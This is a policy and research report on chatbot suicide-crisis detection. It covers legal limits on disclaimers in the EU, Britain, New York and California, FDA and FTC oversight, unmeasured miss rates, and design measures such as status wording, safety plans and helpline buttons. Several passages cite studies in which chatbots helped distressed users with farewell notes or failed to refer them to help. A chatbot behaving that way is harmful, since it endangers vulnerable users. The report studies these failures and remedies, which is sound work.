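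New York's newest law, S9051, uses a much broader definition, covering generative AI that offers "ongoing, adaptive responses" to users, with exceptions for customer service and some workplace tools. But S9051 prohibits certain features for minors and doesn't require detection, so it doesn't extend the older duty to detect. According to Eichen and Leong, Colorado's 2026 law covers any publicly available conversational AI service, at least for its age checks.

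Coverage can also change when one company builds on another's model. California law defines the operator as whoever makes the companion platform available to users. If a small wellness app runs on Claude, its company probably has to maintain the protocol. Anthropic's own detection may not be running in that app, and the smaller company may have nothing equivalent.

### Laws that limit disclaimers

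#### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and counts software as a product, even when people use it through the cloud or a business supplies it for free. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes death or injury, even without proof that it was careless. Injury includes medically recognized harm to psychological health.

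Article 15 of the directive bars contracts and national laws from excluding or limiting liability towards the injured person under the directive. A cap such as the $100 in OpenAI's US terms could not limit such a claim. Courts can still reduce damages if the injured person was partly at fault.

A disclaimer could still affect whether the product is defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts consider how the manufacturer presented it. But according to the directive's preamble, warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

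Under Article 7, courts must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" has failed to fulfil that purpose. The preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example. Of the laws described here, this provision comes closest to treating a missed crisis as a defect. An operator would argue that a chatbot's purpose is conversation, but a family could argue that Trusted Contact's only purpose is to prevent harm. The outcome may depend on whether the court judges the feature or the whole chatbot. A smoke alarm can miss some fires without being defective, so the court would also need some idea of how often a good crisis detector misses.

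Under the directive, once a family has presented a plausible case, a court can order the operator to disclose relevant evidence, which might include internal figures on sensitivity. If the operator refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the operator proves otherwise. The family would normally still have to show that the defect caused the death.

Harm from a version released before the deadline would generally fall under the older rules. This exception may not matter for long if courts treat a major update as a new product, because operators update their models often.

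#### Death and negligence in Britain

In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars businesses from using a contract or notice to exclude or restrict their liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now contains the same rule for dealings with consumers. Because the rule covers notices, an operator couldn't avoid it by moving the disclaimer from its terms to a help page, and the rule could also protect a trusted contact who never signed a contract.

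Under the 2015 Act, agreeing to a "sole risk" term or knowing about it is not enough to show that a person voluntarily accepted the risk.

However, the ban protects only people who already have a claim, so a family must still show that the operator owed a duty of care and breached it, and that this caused the harm. An operator might argue that its warning prevented any duty from arising, leaving no liability to exclude. The House of Lords rejected a similar argument from surveyors in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a case about careless house valuations. Unlike a disclaimer, advice to keep phoning someone because the software misses many crises helps people protect themselves, and British law gives an operator no reason to leave it out.

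The rule covers defects only when they result from negligence. It is uncertain whether Britain's separate product liability statute of 1987 covers software supplied online.

#### New York's two attempts

New York's S9051 voids any contract term meant to waive liability under the law, or to shift it to someone else in exchange for access to the product (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek damages and up to $25,000 per violation.

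But the ban on waivers applies only to liability for breaking that law. The law prohibits twelve kinds of unsafe feature for minors, including output that promotes suicide or encourages a child to keep conversations secret. The twelve don't include failing to notice a crisis. The statute could therefore prevent an operator from disclaiming liability for a chatbot that encouraged a child's suicide without affecting the operator's disclaimer of crisis detection.

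Two of the prohibitions might make detection harder. New York bars a companion from using information about a minor's mental health that it acquired more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. OpenAI's safety notes appear to do this by carrying signs of danger from one chat to the next. California's SB 1119 avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory. New York also bars unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Asking "are you safe tonight?" after a child mentions suicide is surely a direct response, but a cautious operator might avoid asking after a vaguer remark. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the law and could clarify both points.

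S7263, an older New York bill, explicitly addresses disclaimers. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 7263--A* (2025), would stop operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, such as a doctor, psychologist or lawyer. An operator couldn't escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine, but it would have a defence if the user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

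The original bill let individuals sue for actual damages. The amended version leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day.

S7263 is not law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and lists no later action. The legislature finished its regular session that week, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, which doesn't mention S7263 among the bills that passed. The two-year legislative term ends in December, so the sponsors would normally have to reintroduce it.

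Even if it passed, the bill would do little about missed crises, because a chatbot that never pretends to be a therapist could miss every one without breaking it. The same is true of laws already in force elsewhere. California's AB 489 bars developers and deployers from implying that a licensed health professional provides the AI's output (Epstein Becker Green, *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*). Since July 2026, Tennessee has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). These laws could still reduce misplaced trust, because people who think they are talking to a therapist may expect a therapist's vigilance.

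An older California provision, section 1668 of the Civil Code, may matter more. It makes contracts unenforceable if their object is to exempt someone from responsibility for violating the law, whether wilfully or negligently. SB 243 doesn't ban waivers, but a family could use section 1668 to argue that OpenAI's terms can't waive a claim under SB 243. They would first have to show that failing to detect the crisis violated the statute.

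### How the company presents the product

#### Intended use and the WHOOP letter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Under its regulations, the FDA can infer the intended use from labels, advertising, other statements and the product's design, rather than simply accepting the maker's description.

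The fitness company WHOOP tested the limits of this rule with Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gave users of its wearable band a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP called it a wellness feature, not a medical one. The FDA disagreed in a warning letter dated 14 July 2025, reasoning that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. WHOOP disputed this and kept offering the feature.

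By the same reasoning, software that identifies a particular person as at risk of suicide might be a medical device even if its operator disclaims diagnosis. The argument is plausible for a system that assesses the severity of the risk and alerts a relative. It is weaker for a helpline banner, which is closer to a poster in a railway station. The FDA appears not to have applied this reasoning to the crisis features of any general-purpose chatbot.

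The agency has since moved partly towards WHOOP's position. Its revised guidance on wellness products, issued in January 2026, allows some low-risk wearables to estimate blood pressure without its review if the company presents the figures purely as wellness information. The change gives more weight to presentation, but it doesn't obviously extend to crisis detectors. A detector that could miss a suicide risk is hard to describe as low-risk, and looking for people in danger isn't promoting a healthy lifestyle.

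On 6 November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the FDA had authorized at that point. Much of the discussion was about a hypothetical chatbot for treating adults with depression, including how it should respond to suicidal thoughts. The committee only advises the FDA, and it was considering products whose makers claim they provide treatment. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not provide treatment, although many people use it for much the same purpose.

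#### Fine print and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading claims, including claims about products that aren't medical devices. It judges an ad by the overall impression the ad gives a reasonable member of its audience. If a company aims a claim at worried parents, the FTC considers how a reasonable parent would understand it.

In its guidance for online advertisers, the FTC explains that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't cure a false one. For example, an operator could qualify an announcement about alerts by putting "Alerts may be delayed" next to it. But if the operator announced that it always alerts parents when a child is in danger, and disclosed on its help page that it often doesn't, the disclosure would contradict the claim and the FTC could still treat the announcement as deceptive. A disclaimer has to be consistent with the claim,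 close to it and easy to notice.

Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. In November 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools, alleging that it had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy and lets some schools cancel their contracts. Buyers of crisis detection, like buyers of scanners, can't easily see what the system missed.

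Under FTC law, an operator that advertised "we detect 95% of crises" would need good evidence for the figure, but one that says only that it "may" notify a contact makes hardly any claim to test. The law therefore discourages exaggeration, but it doesn't require operators to measure their miss rates and may encourage them to stay vague. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, but states have similar laws, and eight states have used theirs against OpenAI.

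### A protocol can exist and still miss

An operator could publish a sensible protocol, refer many thousands of people to helplines and still miss most crises. The referral counts that California, Oregon and Washington require won't reveal this. Suppose an operator reports 100,000 referrals in a year, each for a different person who had expressed suicidal thoughts. Its software missed about 11,000 such people if it catches 90% of them and 150,000 if it catches 40%, but the published count is the same either way. False alarms would also raise the count without helping anyone.

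The terms "reasonable efforts" and "evidence-based methods" could become more definite over time. New York's attorney general might compare one operator's results with its competitors' and argue that a system that reacts to one in five plain statements falls short. The state would first have to run its own test conversations or obtain the operator's data.

California's audits might produce some of this information. By January 2029, large operators that allow children must have an independent auditor document how they tested whether their safeguards work. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The attorney general can obtain a full report only for cause and must keep it confidential, while the public gets a high-level summary. SB 1119 doesn't require the summary to include a miss rate.

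A bill analysis from the California State Assembly describes a stricter proposal, under which companies would have to identify a crisis from context "rather than keyword detection alone" and a human moderator would decide what to do next. The proposal would regulate how companies detect crises but not how well they do it, and a system that reads context can still miss a crisis.

An operator seeking FDA authorization would normally submit evidence of how well its detector performs, including how often it misses a crisis. Operators have little reason to seek authorization, because as long as the FDA accepts that a general-purpose chatbot isn't intended for medical use, they can offer crisis detection without showing any regulator its sensitivity.

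## What can keep reliance in line with performance?

No study has shown how to keep people's reliance on crisis detection in line with how well it works. Research on other systems suggests that it helps to tell people exactly when they are unprotected and to make the next step easy. Asking people to be more vigilant does little, and even machines that check whether people are paying attention have had mixed results.

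The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. For crisis detection, the most important expectation to correct is that a person is safe if the system hasn't flagged a crisis.

### Showing what the system is doing

An operator could show whether monitoring is running, whether the software has flagged a conversation, and whether anyone has been told. OpenAI already warns Trusted Contact users that it may alert their contact, but the contact sees nothing until a message arrives.

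Some of the evidence for showing a system's current state comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. The pilots with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed a response that wasn't working.

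That display showed pilots when to doubt the aid. A "not flagged" label on a chat would do the opposite during a missed crisis, because it would appear when the software had failed to detect the danger. A display like the pilots' would help only if the software could detect when a conversation was hard to judge.

A negative medical test is a closer parallel to an unflagged conversation. NIHR (2024), a British funder of health research, describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues on messages about rapid Covid tests. These tests can miss up to half of infections in people without symptoms. In March 2021, 1,200 UK adults imagined getting a negative result. Of those shown only the result, 54% understood that they were probably, but not certainly, free of infection. With the health service's existing message, that they were likely not infectious, 71% understood this. Adding "But there is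 still a chance you may be infectious" raised the figure to 89%. The health service then updated its message.

People rated their likelihood of taking precautions at about 6.4 out of 7 with or without the extra sentence, but England was in lockdown, so the ratings had little room to rise. A similar sentence for trusted contacts would probably improve their understanding and take little effort to add, but it is unknown whether they would phone more often.

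False reassurance from a negative result is common in some settings but not all. *Introducing a low-risk breast screening pathway into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* cites a study in which half of the people who had tested negative as cystic fibrosis carriers wrongly believed three years later that they could not be carriers. It also cites a review of cancer screening that found no strong link between negative results and false reassurance.

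Operators would therefore do better to show the states that call for action, such as "monitoring is off on this account", and leave out "not flagged". A woman who turned monitoring off for privacy may not want her brother to know, so she could decide at set-up whether he sees that message. If users see each flag as it happens, someone who wants to avoid an alert could learn which words trigger one.

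### "No person has been alerted"

A user who sees a helpline banner may assume that the system has also alerted someone. Adding "No person has been alerted" beside the banner would correct that belief while the user is deciding what to do, which is when warnings seem to work best. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes similarly exact wording. The researchers told participants that the team might see whether they selected a crisis service, but "cannot see what you communicate or share with the support lines".

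If the line appears only with the banner, it can't help when the software misses a crisis. A permanent line would also be visible then, but users would probably stop noticing it. No published experiment appears to have tested either version on chatbot users. The line could also hurt someone hoping for rescue, so the operator should put a way to reach a person directly below it.

### Miss rates by type of case

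A single overall miss rate would obscure the differences that matter most to families. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed tests of chatbots and found that performance falls when someone discloses risk indirectly, ambiguously or gradually, as teenagers often do. In one study they cite, chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect statements at least 20% of the time.

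Chatbots' performance also depends on the task. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes more than 50,000 conversations that the non-profit Transluce simulated with dozens of models. The leading models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing or farewell notes when the user was clearly distressed. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

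These findings mostly concern chatbots' replies. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the helpline Crisis Text Line, describe research on real-time detection in consumer chatbots as "virtually nonexistent". An operator could fill that gap by publishing separate miss rates for plain statements, hints, writing tasks and long conversations, and by reporting results for banners and alerts separately.

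Many people might not know how to use the figures. One group in the Covid experiment saw the extra sentence and a diagram showing how many infections a test would miss if it caught only half. Their understanding was not clearly better than that of people who saw the sentence alone (91% compared with 89%, a difference that could be chance). They also rated the tests as more accurate (5.95 out of 7 compared with 5.61), perhaps because numbers look scientific. Understanding was lower among people with less education or weaker numeracy.

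*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias in an invented medical task. But participants could see the tissue samples they were judging, whereas a trusted contact can't see the conversation. Miss rates would probably be most useful to regulators, clinicians and journalists, who could use them to compare products. Families need a sentence based on those rates, such as "It often misses hints, so keep asking how she is."

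Publication has drawbacks for operators. A poor figure could appear in a lawsuit, and an operator might tune its detector to the published categories and neglect others.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

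In the three forcing designs, people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. In the comparison designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation and sometimes the AI's stated confidence. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient on the questions the AI got wrong.

| What people had | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake | Made another mistake |
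|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable | 51% |
| Suggestion with explanation | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Suggestion with forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all questions, forcing was no better than an explanation. Adding the AI's confidence to the explanation also made no significant difference.

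People found the forcing designs more complex, and the better a design protected them from the AI's mistakes, the less they tended to like it. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among them, the share who got the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Later tests are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written, some with deliberate errors. Some participants first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. None of these groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they accepted flawed work.

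Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless call the assumptions exercise the most effective because it did significantly better than the what-if exercise. That is a weak recommendation, since neither exercise clearly did better than the control, and in one of their statistical models the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than the control.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about violence. *Who Does What?* notes that forcing has sometimes made automation bias worse.

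Forcing also can't help when the system misses a crisis, because people then have no advice to question. Making someone in danger wait 30 seconds for a phone number would be indefensible. Friction makes more sense at set-up, for example when a man agrees to be his sister's trusted contact. OpenAI could ask him how often he talks to her now and when he will next call her if he hears nothing. Answering would take him a minute, though nobody has tested whether it would keep him phoning.

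### Safety plans

A safety plan, which lists coping steps and people to contact, is a more established backup. Once someone has it on paper or on their phone, they can use it whether or not software detects a crisis.

Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at emergency departments for US veterans. At some hospitals, staff helped patients make a safety plan and phoned them after they went home. About 3% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with 5.3% of patients at hospitals that gave the usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the phone calls may have caused much of the difference.

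The result therefore doesn't show that a plan made with a chatbot would help as much. Claude's banner already leads to a tool for making one. Such a tool should prompt the user to name specific people and to save the plan outside the chat, so that the plan can serve as a backup.

### A direct connection instead of a number

With a button that starts a call or chat, a person in crisis doesn't have to copy and dial a number. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tested such a button on the website of the Dutch national helpline. About 3,800 people a month take the helpline's anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% score as severe, but fewer than 10% of all test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

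The trial randomized 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had said they weren't very likely to make contact. Half received standard advice. The others received text tailored to their reason for not calling, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. Everyone who reached the end had to click either "exit" or "helpline". Of those who saw the tailored text, 33.1% clicked "helpline", compared with 35.7% of those who saw the standard text, so tailoring made no detectable difference.

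The button may have mattered more than the text. Only 772 people finished, but even if everyone who dropped out is counted as not using the button, about 22% used it, more than twice the usual share. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the people in the trial had volunteered for research and the helpline didn't randomly withhold the button from anyone. Clicking the button also doesn't mean that someone went on to talk to a counsellor.

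Persuasion may work better when it encourages people to use crisis services. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a short automated exercise on the mental health app Koko that addressed people's reasons for not using these services. People who received the exercise were 23% more likely to report using crisis services than those who received only a referral.

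The most common reason the Dutch participants gave for not calling was that their problems weren't serious enough. Someone who thinks this could easily take a missing banner as confirmation that their problems aren't serious. A helpline button that is always visible would avoid this because it doesn't depend on detection.

Getting through to a helpline may help. All nine studies of telephone helplines in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reported less suicidal distress afterwards, though several compared the same callers before and after, and some callers might have felt better anyway. Reaching a helpline doesn't guarantee further care. In a study described in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, 41.9% of 654 callers had followed through on a referral when interviewers phoned them about two weeks later.

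Zuromski and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether transferring a chatbot user live to a counsellor improves outcomes. Operators hold the data on how many users click on the help they are shown. The main burden of live transfers would fall on helplines. If 1% of the million or so people who discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week pressed a button to be transferred, helplines would get about 10,000 more contacts a week. Transferring users into a long queue could be worse than giving them a helpline's phone number.

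### Consistency, updates and incident reports

People can learn what to expect from a system only if it treats similar cases alike. ChatGPT Health's banner disappeared in one scenario when researchers added normal laboratory results. An operator could look for such failures by changing irrelevant details in thousands of test conversations and counting how often the response changes. But people in flight simulations stopped checking an aid whose reliability never varied, so an operator that makes its detector more consistent has more reason to tell people which cases it consistently misses.

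Operators could also run the same tests before every update and hold back a version that misses more crises. They would have to keep adding harder cases, because the latest models score almost perfectly on some tests and young people's language changes quickly. Testing takes time, and delaying an update can also delay safety improvements.

If an operator withdraws a safeguard, it should tell both the user and the contact beforehand so that they can agree on another arrangement. Sending each of them a short message would take almost no effort.

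Incident reports could reveal misses that don't appear in the operator's own records. Families, contacts and helplines would need a simple way to report that someone had been in danger and no alert was sent. Most misses would go unreported, so the reports couldn't be used to calculate a miss rate, but they could show that the system repeatedly misses a certain phrase or type of conversation. They would also expose very private events and create evidence for lawsuits, so operators may hesitate to collect them.

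Outside ratings could add pressure. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* scores apps on seven qualities, including ease of access, clarity and onboarding, but not on how often they miss a crisis.

### What driver monitoring achieved

Some cars check whether drivers are paying attention as well as asking them to. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot monitored their attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. If a driver ignored its reminders, the warnings escalated until the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot.

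According to Electronics360, the drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings over more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or roughly one every three miles. *Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems* reports that they responded too slowly to prevent escalation only 72 times, 16 of which ended in a lockout.

Judged by drivers' responses to the warnings, the monitoring worked about 98% of the time. But some drivers learned the timing and carried on with other activities, stopping the alerts with quick movements. The system measured hands on the wheel, which is easy to fake, rather than eyes on the road. The sample was only fourteen drivers, and cars that watch the driver's face may do better.

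OpenAI could similarly ask a trusted contact to confirm each month that they have spoken to the user. A busy contact might soon tap "yes" as automatically as the drivers nudged the wheel. Checking the contact's call records would be more reliable, but far too intrusive for a voluntary favour.

Letting people share the task may work better. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers are more inclined to take an active role when they can share the steering with the system. Similarly, a contact might get a reminder to phone his sister at times they have chosen together, whether or not the software has flagged anything. This would give him a regular role, but it might make her feel supervised.

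### An experiment on wording and status

One experiment could test several of these measures together. Researchers would recruit adults who use chatbots for emotional support but aren't in crisis, and ask them to imagine having written a conversation that hints at serious distress. No helpline banner would appear. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of two wordings and, independently, to one of three kinds of status feedback.

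| | No status shown | "Monitoring is on" | "Monitoring is on. Not flagged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not rely on this feature alone" | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| "No person has been alerted" | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |

The main outcome would be willingness to contact a person. Participants would rate how likely they were to do so, then choose either to leave or to open a message to someone they trust. Both measures are necessary because in the Dutch trial, the tailored text raised people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline (2.78 versus 2.55 out of 5) but did not increase use of the button. The researchers would also ask whether participants thought anyone had been told.

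If "not flagged" reassures people falsely, groups 3 and 6 should be less willing to contact someone than groups 1 and 4. Suppose 45% of people with no status feedback open a message. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%, the researchers would need about 375 people for each kind of feedback, or 1,125 in all. If as many dropped out as in the Dutch trial, they would have to recruit nearly 1,800. They should also run a second version with a real-looking alert to check that the new wording doesn't make people slower to act on one.

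The results would come from people imagining distress, who may behave differently from people in despair. People in despair can also be studied. An ethics committee approved the Dutch trial, in which everyone randomized had severe suicidal thoughts. Participants gave consent, stayed anonymous and needed less than ten minutes, while people already likely to call went straight to the helpline's contact details.

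In studies of people at risk, researchers should vary only which true statements participants receive. They couldn't ethically stage a miss, switch off a safeguard or tell someone in danger that nothing had been flagged. Every group should keep full access to crisis services, as in the trials planned in *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources*, which keep the usual crisis messages in place for all participants.

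Anonymity would make people more willing to take part, but researchers couldn't find out whether participants later spoke to anyone. The Dutch team accepted that limit. A follow-up study would need participants' contact details and a plan for responding if someone was in danger, and participants who knew about the plan might rely on the researchers instead.
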